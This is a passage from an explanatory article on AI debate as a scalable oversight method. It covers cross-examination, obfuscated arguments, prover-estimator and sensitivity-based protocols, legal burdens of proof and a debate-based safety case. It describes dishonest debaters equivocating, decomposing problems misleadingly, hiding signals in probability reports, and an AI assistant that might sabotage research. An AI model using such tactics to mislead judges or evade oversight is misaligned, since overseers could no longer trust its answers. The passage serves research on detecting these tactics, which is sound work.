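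At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many online crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only a single explanation. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the debates also failed with able, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour judging. The researchers then aimed for a format in which judges would find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

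The dishonest debaters often escaped by being evasive. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and added a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions and objections the debaters had dealt with, and a list of open challenges would have helped them. It would have helped less against another tactic, in which the dishonest debater broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true claims about the parts.

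Barnes and colleagues tried formal styles of argument, commitments made in advance, and recursive debates, in which each round narrows to one disputed claim from the round before. They mention the formal styles only in passing, so their experience does not count as a test of any particular dialogue game. But ambiguity was a problem in all the stricter formats.

In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water doesn't have to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. The debater switched to whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. The honest debater had only 250 characters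 to explain the switch to the judge, and often failed. The judge couldn't just rule against vague statements, because honest debaters make them too.

A debater can equivocate by arguing from X and "if X then Y" to Y, when X has one reading that is true but doesn't imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. The equivocation can't be detected from a commitment store, because the store holds the sentence X only once and contains no contradiction.

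On the podcast AXRP, Barnes recalled that the original plan was to have debaters write down before the debate every claim they might need. This was unworkable because nobody can prepare for every question a hostile opponent might ask.

### Questioning a copy of the debater

The team settled on a way to obtain commitments only when someone needs them, which they call cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater right after each statement. The opponent may later question that copy, which has no record of the debate after that point. The 2019 rules limited the question and the answer to 200 characters each. The opponent could ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

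In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the same device works by erasing the opponent's memory of the current context and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The debaters then carry that answer back into the main debate. This is easy to do with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) suggests either running several copies of a model that cannot communicate with each other or removing the debate's earlier messages from the model's input.

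Suppose the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows them to the judge. A copy can't pick the convenient meaning, because it has no information about which part of the argument is under attack. The prosecutor in Prakken's example used a similar approach, asking about summer holidays before the witness could see why they mattered.

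Barnes and colleagues also give an example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To defend the total, the debater has to split it into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second figure is right only if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime left is 7. When the honest debater asks what "between" means, the dishonest debater's copy answers that it excludes 5. The remaining question is whether there are two primes from 6 to 10, which the judge can check.

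A debater therefore has to settle the details of its argument early or risk visible inconsistency. This gives the benefit of advance commitment without the impossible task of listing every commitment beforehand. An ambiguous statement is also taken to mean what its speaker would have said if asked to clarify it immediately.

For human debaters, who cannot be copied, Barnes and colleagues proposed that when an answer seems to have shifted to suit the argument, the two sides should go back to the earlier round, fix the answer and replay the debate from there.

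### What cross-examination adds in theory

In the analogy with computational complexity, cross-examination extends the questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and which theorists believe is larger. In an ordinary debate, debaters can refer precisely only to things they have room to describe to the judge. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, too long to fit in any transcript.

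A debater might claim to be able to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. A short rule determines which countries are neighbours, but the map has too many countries for anyone to write the colouring down. The opponent can still test the claim by asking one copy of the debater for the colour of a country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Copies that cannot communicate can be sure of giving consistent answers only if they all follow a colouring fixed in advance. If that colouring gives two neighbours the same colour, the opponent can expose the mistake by asking about those two countries. If there is no fixed colouring, the opponent can ask several copies about the same country until their answers conflict.

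However, the opponent has to know where to ask. In *Debate update*, published later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano point out that the NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A debater with limited computing power may be sure that the colouring contains a mistake but be unable to find it, which makes the colouring an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for such arguments. A newer form of debate is designed to avoid them, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists how to add cross-examination to it as an open problem.

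*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves a more modest result for debaters with limited computing power. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other names a step that it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. With cross-examination, this method works for any polynomial-time computation, and the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the computation.

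### How far to trust consistent answers

The practical evidence from 2019 for cross-examination is thin. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples but give no accuracy figures. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) offers some indirect support. Wu, Jiang and Aragam gave 26 models the same tasks in different but neutral contexts. Across six benchmarks, answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. Consistency is therefore a useful sign of correctness on average, although a model can repeat the same mistake in every context.

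Inconsistency doesn't prove dishonesty either. If an honest copy gives a stray answer 5% of the time, an opponent who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one, and the 2019 rules let the opponent show the judge that answer and leave out the rest. GPT-4o was much noisier than that when Hao and colleagues sent it identical requests. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer.

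Barnes and colleagues also worried about how cross-examination would affect training. A debater gains if its answers match those of its own copies but surprise the opponent, which is another copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates lose unless they all choose the same move, but they have no secret way to agree on one. Barnes and colleagues suspected that there is no stable way to play such a game, so training might produce erratic behaviour.

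Even a debater whose answers are all consistent and accurate can choose which true things to say and how to frame them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. In each round, a debater reports a probability, and the judge tolerates small errors. By adjusting its reports slightly, the debater can signal something unrelated to the question and still win with a correct answer. Each report reveals very little, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking recent rounds together for persistent discrepancies, which limits this signalling but gives the judge more work. Commitment stores have the same weakness, because an evaluator who checks the entries one at a time will miss a slant that runs through all of them.

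### Making agents state their grounds

A debate format can also require agents to state their commitments explicitly as they argue. Wang and Yang (2026) tried this in *The Consistency Illusion*, using multi-agent debate without a separate judge. Three agents running the same model answered a medical question independently, read one another's responses and answered again. A majority vote then decided the group's answer.

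The Grounded Debate Protocol instructs each agent to label the parts of its response. A CLAIM is a single medical assertion that could turn out to be false. A GROUND is a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. In the second round, the agent adds a STANCE, in which it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim by another agent and justifies this in one sentence. An agent that disagrees must supply a GROUND of its own. Agents may change their answers only if they find a factual error in their own reasoning or read a more compelling GROUND.

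These labels resemble the claims, reasons, concessions and counterarguments of a dialogue game. But no label covers challenges or retractions, there is no commitment store, and the rules are only instructions that an agent might ignore.

To measure the effect, Wang and Yang devised CARA, short for Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment. It applies only to agents that chose the majority answer, and measures whether they also gave similar reasons. A program splits each agent's response into steps and compares every step r of one agent with every step s of another:

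align(r, s) = −1 if a language model trained to detect contradictions puts their probability of conflict above 0.7; otherwise, it is the similarity of the two steps in meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Each step then receives the score of its best match in the other agent's response. CARA averages these scores in both directions and over all pairs of agreeing agents, then rescales the result to a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Yang also report the contradiction rate, the share of best matches that the program marks as contradictions. As they write the formula, a step counts as a contradiction only if it conflicts with every step in the other response, because any step it doesn't conflict with would be a better match, so a rate computed this way could miss many real conflicts.

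Wang and Yang tested the protocol with Qwen 2.5 72B on 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which has more answer options per question.

| Measure | Ordinary debate, before → after | Grounded Debate Protocol, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rate, MedQA | 10.4% → 3.5% | 11.7% → 9.8% |
| Similarity of reasoning, MedQA | 0.801 → 0.787 | 0.835 → 0.912 |
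| Contradiction rate, MedThink-Bench | 14.4% → 5.4% | 13.7% → 12.7% |
| Similarity of reasoning, MedThink-Bench | 0.801 → 0.769 | 0.836 → 0.914 |

After ordinary debate, agents that agreed on an answer contradicted one another less, but their reasons had also become less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They suggest that agents under pressure to revise delete conflicting steps without replacing them with shared reasoning. An evaluator who counted only contradictions would have seen a large improvement.

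The grounded protocol scored much higher on CARA than ordinary debate. The difference was 1.43 standard deviations on MedQA and 1.62 on MedThink-Bench. It was 1.99 in a repeat with Llama 3.3 70B on only 100 questions.

Missing data weaken part of this result. CARA has no value when all three agents give different answers, which happened on 15.2% of MedQA questions and 14.2% of MedThink-Bench questions after ordinary debate, compared with 0.4% of each under the grounded protocol. The questions that dropped out were probably harder than average. If all of them counted as fully contradictory, ordinary debate would have a contradiction rate of 18.2% on MedQA and 18.8% on MedThink-Bench, compared with 10.8% and 16.1% for agents that voted without debate. The apparent fall in contradictions would then become a rise. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the fall depends on which questions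 remain. The finding that ordinary debate doesn't bring agents' reasoning closer together is more robust, although on MedQA the difference from voting without debate was negligible.

The large gain on CARA may also be weak evidence of better reasoning. Agents that have to comment on one another's claims will use the same vocabulary, which raises their similarity. When Wang and Yang removed the labels, the effect shrank by only 6–10%, but the comments on other agents' claims were still there. When three medically trained annotators rated how well 50 pairs of responses agreed in their reasoning, their ratings correlated only weakly with CARA (0.26).

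The protocol didn't make the answers more accurate. Compared with voting without debate, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower on both sets of questions with Qwen and 6 points lower with Llama. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Wang and Yang do not claim that the protocol improves accuracy. On MedThink-Bench, they also measured what share of the reasoning steps listed by medical experts appeared in the agents' responses. The share was highest without debate, at 88.8%, and fell less after grounded debate (85.6%) than after ordinary debate (80.2%).

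The protocol is more promising as a way to expose errors. Wang and Yang examined the 50 least aligned cases in which each system still reached the right answer. On MedQA, agents relied on contradictory premises in 2 of these cases after ordinary debate and in 12 after grounded debate. On MedThink-Bench, the number rose from 1 to 15. In one case about blood loss, two agents said blood vessel resistance falls, when it rises, and then corrected themselves. Wang and Yang think vaguer responses would have hidden such errors, but the format may also have caused some of them by making agents state more facts. Either way, a debate with more recorded contradictions can be more useful to an overseer than one with fewer, because the overseer can see what to check.

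### How a debater could keep a clean record

If evaluators scored debaters on their commitments, debaters would have a reason to commit to as little as possible. Ana could say that the painting "may well have" belonged to the duke, and no discovery about the inventory would contradict her. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a debater who gives a noncommittal answer about a claim should lose the right to use that claim later. If Ana will not say whether the duke owned the painting, she cannot use his ownership to date it.

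That rule would be unfair to a debater who is honestly unsure, so it helps to let debaters commit to probabilities. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a model that reviews research on caffeine and learning and assigns a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the model loses unless the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%.

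The scoring also has to discourage exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that is 98% likely to be true, and a dishonest debater who puts it at 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever's probability was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore use a scoring rule under which honest probabilities do best on average. One such rule penalizes each debater by the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The average penalty is then 0.098 for the honest debater and 0.184 for the dishonest one, who is penalized much more heavily when the claim turns out to be false.

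Scoring commitments could also discourage debaters from admitting mistakes, but a dispute can't end unless someone gives way. Krabbe recommends making retraction "just a bit costly" through its consequences for the speaker's other arguments.

In one of his examples, Wilma argues that the fine skating weather will hold because the almanac announces a good season. Bruce replies that the almanac also announces a storm. Wilma then asks why anyone should trust the almanac. She is free to stop trusting it, but if she does, she loses her own argument along with Bruce's and has to turn to the weather reports.

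The counts in the painting example follow the same principle, since they never penalize a retraction as such. Ana's record would have improved if she had openly withdrawn her claim about the original paint. She would have lost the argument from the cracks, which she was not entitled to use anyway. However, the counts cannot stop a judge from holding an honest withdrawal against her.

Debaters should not be free to retract points that both sides have agreed to rely on. Krabbe calls a concession a presumption if a speaker has to justify withdrawing it. If Ana and Ben agree at the start that a laboratory's analysis of the paint is reliable, and Ana rejects the analysis as soon as the laboratory finds titanium, she has to give the judge a reason. An evaluator could mark such points when the debaters agree on them and count any unexplained withdrawals.

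Some commitments never appear in the transcript. When Ana argues from the painting's style, she assumes that no later painter imitated it. Krabbe treats such unstated premises as part of what the arguer has asserted, so Ben may reply "So what?", which grants the stated reason and challenges the unstated one. An evaluator can do the same by adding "if the style is early eighteenth-century, the painting is too" to Ana's store whenever she gives that argument. Adding anything stronger, such as "nobody ever imitates old styles", is riskier because Ana may not believe it or need it. Ben could instead ask a copy of Ana what she was assuming, so that the entry in her store comes from her own answer.

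Finally, a debater can hide a contradiction by changing the wording. "All the paint is original" and "a restorer repainted the sky" share hardly any words, so a program that looked only for a sentence and its exact negation would miss the contradiction. Similarity measures don't solve this, because they are known to be insensitive to negation, which is why CARA uses a separate contradiction detector. Such detectors also make mistakes, so when one reports a contradiction, it is best to question the debater about it. Ben could ask a copy of Ana, saved just after she mentioned the restorer, whether all the paint is original. If the copy says no, Ana has to withdraw her earlier claim, and if it says yes, the judge can compare that answer with what she said about the sky.

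## Who has to prove what, and how strongly?

Ana says that a restorer repainted the sky, Ben doubts it, and neither has any evidence. A record of commitments shows who said what, but not who should lose the point. To decide that, a judge needs a burden of proof, which determines who must support a proposition and who loses if it stays unproved. The judge also needs a proof standard, which determines how strong the support must be. Most formal models of both come from law, and *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports a controversy over how far legal methods apply outside law. AI debate does resemble a trial in having a judge who can apply the burden and the standard.

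### Three burdens in a murder trial

Prakken and Sartor (2009), in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, separate three burdens that lawyers often confuse. In *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (2018), a set of slides, they reduce each one to a question about a proposition P:

- **Burden of production:** who loses on P if nobody offers any evidence for it?
- **Burden of persuasion:** who loses on P at the end if the evidence is evenly balanced?
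- **Tactical burden:** who would probably lose on P if the proceedings stopped now?

In a murder trial, the prosecution must produce evidence that the accused killed the victim intentionally and persuade the court that this is what happened. It doesn't have to anticipate every possible defence. An accused who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence for it, or the court will not consider it. Once that evidence exists, the prosecution must persuade the court beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not self-defence. On this issue, the accused has the burden of production and the prosecution has the burden of persuasion.

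The tactical burden moves back and forth between the parties. After the accused produces evidence of self-defence, the prosecution would probably lose if the trial ended there, so it needs to respond. If the prosecution then finds a witness who saw the accused attack first, the accused needs to respond. The other two burdens don't move this way. A party that has met its burden of production is finished with it, and the burden of persuasion matters only when the court decides.

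In civil cases, the same party usually bears both legal burdens for an exception. A defendant who says she was insane when she agreed to a contract must produce evidence of this and show that it is more likely than not to be true. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses. In a murder trial, by contrast, a defendant whose evidence of self-defence is evenly balanced is acquitted.

Prakken's in/out rule follows the tactical burden, which always falls on whoever is currently behind. It needs an outside decision about the other two.

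### A judge who rules on burdens

Many dialogue games require whoever makes a claim to defend it when asked. *Burden of Proof in Dialogue Games and Dutch Civil Procedure* (Leenes, 2001) compared three legal dialogue games with real procedure and found this rule too simple. A Dutch court can put the burden on a party that has only questioned a claim and is not committed to its opposite. A party must normally prove the facts on which its legal claim depends, but a statute or fairness can change this.

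In one of Leenes's examples, two hunters fire at a grouse and one of them hits a third hunter, who can't tell whose shot it was. Dutch law holds each shooter responsible unless they prove that the shot came from elsewhere. It can also be fair to shift the burden of proof from a patient to the doctor they are suing, because the doctor can more easily prove that the treatment was careful than the patient can prove that it was careless. In 1987, the Dutch Supreme Court left the burden on the patient but required the doctor to supply enough facts to support the denial. A similar rule would suit an AI debate about a long program that one debater wrote. The critic could still have to prove that there is a bug, but the author would have to hand over the test results.

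*A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) adds a judge to the persuasion game. While the parties argue, the judge can exclude a move or assign the burden of production. If one party asks "why p?" and the other replies "why not p?", they are disputing who has the burden, and the judge must decide. Neither party can reply to the ruling. Prakken suggests an extension in which the parties first give arguments about who should have the burden, and the judge decides that dispute like any other.

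In the main example, a plaintiff claims 500 euros under a contract. The defendant doubts the signature on it, and the judge rules that the plaintiff must prove it genuine. The plaintiff points to three similar signatures by the defendant, who produces one that looks different. She also says that she was insane at the time, and shows a court document declaring this. When the plaintiff questions the document, the judge gives him the burden of proving it false, because it looks official. He offers a laboratory report that it is forged, but the judge excludes the report because it arrived too late. Finally, he argues that he couldn't have known about her insanity because she looked normal.

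The judge then decides the case alone and rules for the defendant. He accepts that the signature is genuine but rejects the plaintiff's last argument, because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register.

Two of these rules would need changing for AI debate. Prakken's judge has to end the case if the defendant concedes the main claim or the plaintiff withdraws it. In an AI debate, that would let a debater decide the question by giving up. The judge also raises the point about the register when the plaintiff can no longer answer it. An AI debate judge who knows less than the debaters is more likely to introduce a bad argument, so the debaters should have a chance to reply before the verdict.

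### How strong is strong enough?

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, let each statement have its own proof standard, which can change as a dialogue moves from one stage to the next. Gordon and Walton later extended the model by giving each argument a weight from 0 to 1. An argument counts only if its premises hold. The main standards, including the later additions, are:

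| Standard | A statement meets it if … |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | at least one argument for it counts |
| Preponderance of evidence | the strongest argument for it outweighs the strongest argument against it |
| Clear and convincing evidence | it also has an argument heavier than a threshold α, and its lead over the strongest opposing argument exceeds a threshold β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | in addition, the strongest argument against it weighs less than a threshold γ |
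| Dialectical validity | at least one argument for it counts and no argument against it does |

Suppose Ana claims a patch is safe to install, and the judge sets α = 0.6, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. Ana's best argument is that the patched program ran for a week without crashing, which the judge weighs at 0.8. Ben's best argument is that the patch changes code the tests never reached, which the judge weighs at 0.6. Ana meets the preponderance standard because 0.8 is more than 0.6. She fails the clear and convincing standard because her lead of 0.2 is less than β.

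Ana then shows that the untested code runs only in a mode that few customers use, and the judge lowers the weight of Ben's argument to 0.4. Her lead is now 0.4, so she meets the clear and convincing standard. She still hasn't proved her claim beyond reasonable doubt, because Ben's argument weighs more than 0.2.

These standards compare only the strongest arguments, so Ana would gain nothing by adding ten weak ones. This discourages debaters from overwhelming the judge with minor points, but it also undervalues independent evidence, such as ten witnesses who agree. The weights aren't probabilities, and someone has to assign them. If a clever debater misleads the judge about an argument's strength, the model will produce the wrong result even though it calculates correctly.

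The model also assigns burdens to individual premises. Gordon and colleagues distinguish ordinary premises, which a speaker must support, from assumptions, which stand until someone questions them. An exception defeats an argument only if there is evidence for the exception. If Ana relies on an expert, for example, a judge might require her to show that the expert made the statement, assume that the expert is reliable until Ben questions it, and ignore the possibility of bribery unless Ben has evidence of it.

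### Challenges without end

Leenes points out that in DiaLaw, one of the three games, a player can stall by questioning every new reason, so the game may never end. In Gordon's Pleadings Game, a player can end this kind of questioning by denying the opponent's denial, which leaves the issue for trial.

Dutch courts limit the tactic by treating uncontested facts as true and by accepting well-known facts without proof. Anyone who doubts a well-known fact has to prove it false. Some parties try to get around the rule on uncontested facts by writing that they deny everything they haven't clearly accepted, but Leenes says this doesn't work.

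People can also disagree about what is well known. The Dutch Supreme Court held that a man who had left yew clippings where a horse could eat them was not at fault, because people in general don't know that yew can kill horses. Critics replied that any gardener knows it. An AI debate judge will often face this problem, since facts that are obvious to both debaters may be new to the judge. If both debaters accept such a fact, the judge can reasonably accept it without proof, although the debaters may both be wrong.

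Distinguishing types of premise also helps. Ben can question an assumption without evidence, but must bring evidence if he alleges an exception. Recursive debate limits challenges even more strictly by fixing the number of rounds and letting the critic pursue only one subclaim in each. These limits prevent stalling, but a critic who picks the wrong subclaim loses.

### When nobody can find the flaw

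In the original form of recursive debate, an argument stands unless the opponent points out a flaw, so the burden of proof is on the critic. This seems reasonable, because a critic who can't say what is wrong often has no good objection. The rule worked in the 2018 prime-counting example because Bob could tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted.

A debater can exploit this burden with an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob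 knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it again, and he will almost certainly finish in a range that contains no factor, so Alice wins even though both debaters know she is wrong.

Reversing the burden, so that an argument fails unless its author removes every doubt, would let a critic defeat any long argument by saying that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps, all necessary, and the judge is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the judge should be only about 37% sure of the conclusion, or about 90% sure if each step is 99.9% certain. The honest author may know that every step is right, but can't show this in a debate that examines only a few of them.

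The author could instead write out every step for the critic to check, as in doubly-efficient debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, for a large change to a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. That would give up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that nobody has to write out the parts the debaters don't contest.

### Making doubt answerable

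Prover-estimator debate gives the critic a different task. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to state how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice can earn a small reward if his estimate agrees with her answer.
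2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, so that he can express doubts such as "exactly one of these is false".
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule works out what this implies for the current claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and he loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
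5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the two repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgement of the claim replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice again claims that the number is prime and divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges. As far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. Bob says there is no chance that the number is prime, and that each of the ten subclaims is 90% likely to be true, with exactly one false. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If a judge could check the range directly, she would gain 0.1 the nine times out of ten she was right and lose 0.9 the other time. On average she would gain nothing, so Bob has resisted the false claim without finding the factor.

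Now suppose the number is prime and Alice can verify all ten subclaims. If Bob gives the same estimates, she can choose any range, say that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. Bob therefore loses only a little for his unwarranted doubt, because he has spread one large error over ten subclaims. If he spreads it again in the next round, each error becomes smaller still. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice's later gains can make up for her earlier losses.

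How fast they must rise depends on the argument's stability, written ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs ten subclaims to all be true has ρ = 10, so if each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes can reach 100%.

An argument from a majority can be far more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and Alice says 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If she says only 50 support it, a single error would overturn the majority, and ρ is 50.

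Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, where d is the number of times the debaters break down a claim. For any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if each claim has few subclaims, but the computing power he needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per claim.

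The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice can't gain by making her argument fragile, but an honest Alice may lose if her only argument is fragile. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of fragile arguments, because one bad step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check, and use debate for less exact subclaims.

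The result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the best response to it. If the assumptions hold on nearly every question, Alice answers nearly every question correctly in any such equilibrium. To approximate this in training, developers would update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It is an open question whether ordinary training would find him. The guarantees are also averages over many questions, so they don't apply to any particular answer. A version dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

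### The October 2026 protocol

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems with a simpler procedure that they published in October 2026. It removes Bob's probability estimates altogether:

1. Alice answers the question, divides her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Her answers must imply her claim under an agreed rule.
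2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If the result exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice then has to defend her answer to that subclaim in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

In the example of the 99 studies, Bob would pick at random from the 66 that Alice says support the drug. If the majority doesn't really support it, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so he has about a one in four chance of picking one of them. If she claims only 50, he can object that a single mistake would reverse the result. Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on the studies, but he doesn't have to know which study is bad.

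If Alice's original answer is false, the chance of catching her in one debate is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that could be as low as 1 in 64. One victory for Alice is therefore almost no evidence that she is right. But if the debaters repeat the debate 300 times, Alice has less than a 1% chance of winning every time with a false answer.

An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses if the human judges are correct. This condition matters when debates are repeated. If judges wrongly reject a true subclaim 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 300 debates about 95% of the time. An overseer would then have to compare her loss rate with the judges' known error rate instead of rejecting her after one loss.

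The equilibrium is stronger than in prover-estimator debate. Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgements needed can't fall much further. If every step of the best available argument has sensitivity ρ, any method that can only ask people for judgements needs on the order of ρ^d of them to find a flaw reliably. With six rounds (d = 6), that is about 4,000 judgements for ρ = 4 and a million for ρ = 10. A method that needs fewer would have to use another source of information about how people judge, or make further assumptions about their judgements.

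Both protocols leave the burden of persuasion with Alice and relieve Bob of the burden of producing the flaw, but Alice must find an argument that could survive a few mistakes. A true claim that rests on 50 studies out of 99 fails under the October protocol with a limit of 4, just as a false one would.

### Rival answers and single proposals

When two answers compete, as in the 2018 design, neither has to meet a fixed standard, so the judge applies something close to the preponderance standard. If the best argument for one answer weighs 0.3 and the best argument for the other weighs 0.2, the first answer wins, even though its support is poor and both answers may be wrong.

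When one debater makes a proposal and the other only criticizes it, the judge can reject the proposal without accepting anything else. For example, the critic doesn't need a better bridge design to show that the proposed bridge would collapse. The judge can also set a high standard for acceptance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this division of roles for practical experiments too, especially for open-ended tasks in which someone first has to propose a solution.

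A standard of proof stricter than preponderance suits the training of AI systems, where, as Elasky and colleagues argue, accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one. It works badly for some other decisions. A hospital choosing between two treatments gains little from learning that neither debater has proved a case, so preponderance is the better standard there.

The wording of the question can also decide who has the burden of proof. "Is this program safe?" puts it on the debater who says yes, while "Is this program dangerous?" can put it on the debater who says the program is dangerous. If the evidence is weak, the overseer rejects the program under the first wording and accepts it under the second. The overseer should therefore decide before the debate who has the burden, based on which mistake would do more harm.

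### What a developer would have to prove

A safety case puts the burden on the developer, who must argue from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI research assistant inside an AI company, which might sabotage the work by producing false results. The company trains it by prover-estimator debate and continues the training while it is in use. The developer then has to defend four claims:

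1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

All four must hold, so a reader who thinks each is 90% likely, independently of the others, should be only about 66% confident in the whole case.

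The claims depend on someone finding a way to show that the system isn't holding back good strategies during training, such as a counterargument that would expose it. The debate protocol must also prevent obfuscated arguments from winning, and people must judge the final subclaims reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer can make a strong case of this kind yet. They suggest combining such a case with independent evidence, such as tests of how the system behaves when it has a chance to do harm.

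Stability affects how useful the method is more than how safe it is. If the system can't find a stable argument, the protocol returns no answer instead of a false one. But a method that often returns no answer would be of little use to researchers.

### A verdict of "not proved"

An overseer can leave a question open, run more debates or ask someone else. A court has to decide the case even when the law or the evidence is unclear, and burdens of proof make that possible, as Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*. Prakken and Sartor's logic already allows a question to stay open, since the judge may be convinced that a claim is true, convinced that it is false, or neither.

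A judge of AI debates could apply the rules about burdens as follows:

1. Before the debate, write down the claim, who has to establish it and the proof standard.
2. Require the proposer to support the main premises without being asked. Require the critic to give some evidence for any exceptional circumstance.
3. If the critic suspects a flaw but can't find it, work out how many subclaims would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. If one or two would be enough, don't accept the claim without checking every step. If many would, check a random sample.
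4. At the end, apply the standard both to the claim and to its opposite. If neither meets it, the verdict is "not proved".

When the arguments about the patch stood at 0.8 and 0.6, for example, neither "safe" nor "not safe" met the clear and convincing standard, so the verdict would have been "not proved". A judge who asked only which debater had argued better would have chosen Ana and installed the patch.

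Nobody has tested these criteria on real debates. There is some evidence that an AI judge could follow written rules of this kind. In an experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and human judges decided which state's law governs an accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while the human judges did so 52% of the time. But deciding how much weight an argument deserves is harder than applying a known rule, particularly when the debaters are trying to mislead the judge.

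The verdict also has to affect the debaters' rewards. If "not proved" counts as a win for the critic, the critic can gain by confusing the judge. If it counts as a draw, a dishonest proposer risks little by trying an obfuscated argument. Prover-estimator debate offers one solution, because it penalizes the estimator for unwarranted doubts. In an ordinary debate, the critic could likewise estimate the probability of a flaw, and an overseer could score those estimates by thoroughly checking a random sample of the debates.

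## Do dialogue-game verdicts agree with human and AI judges?

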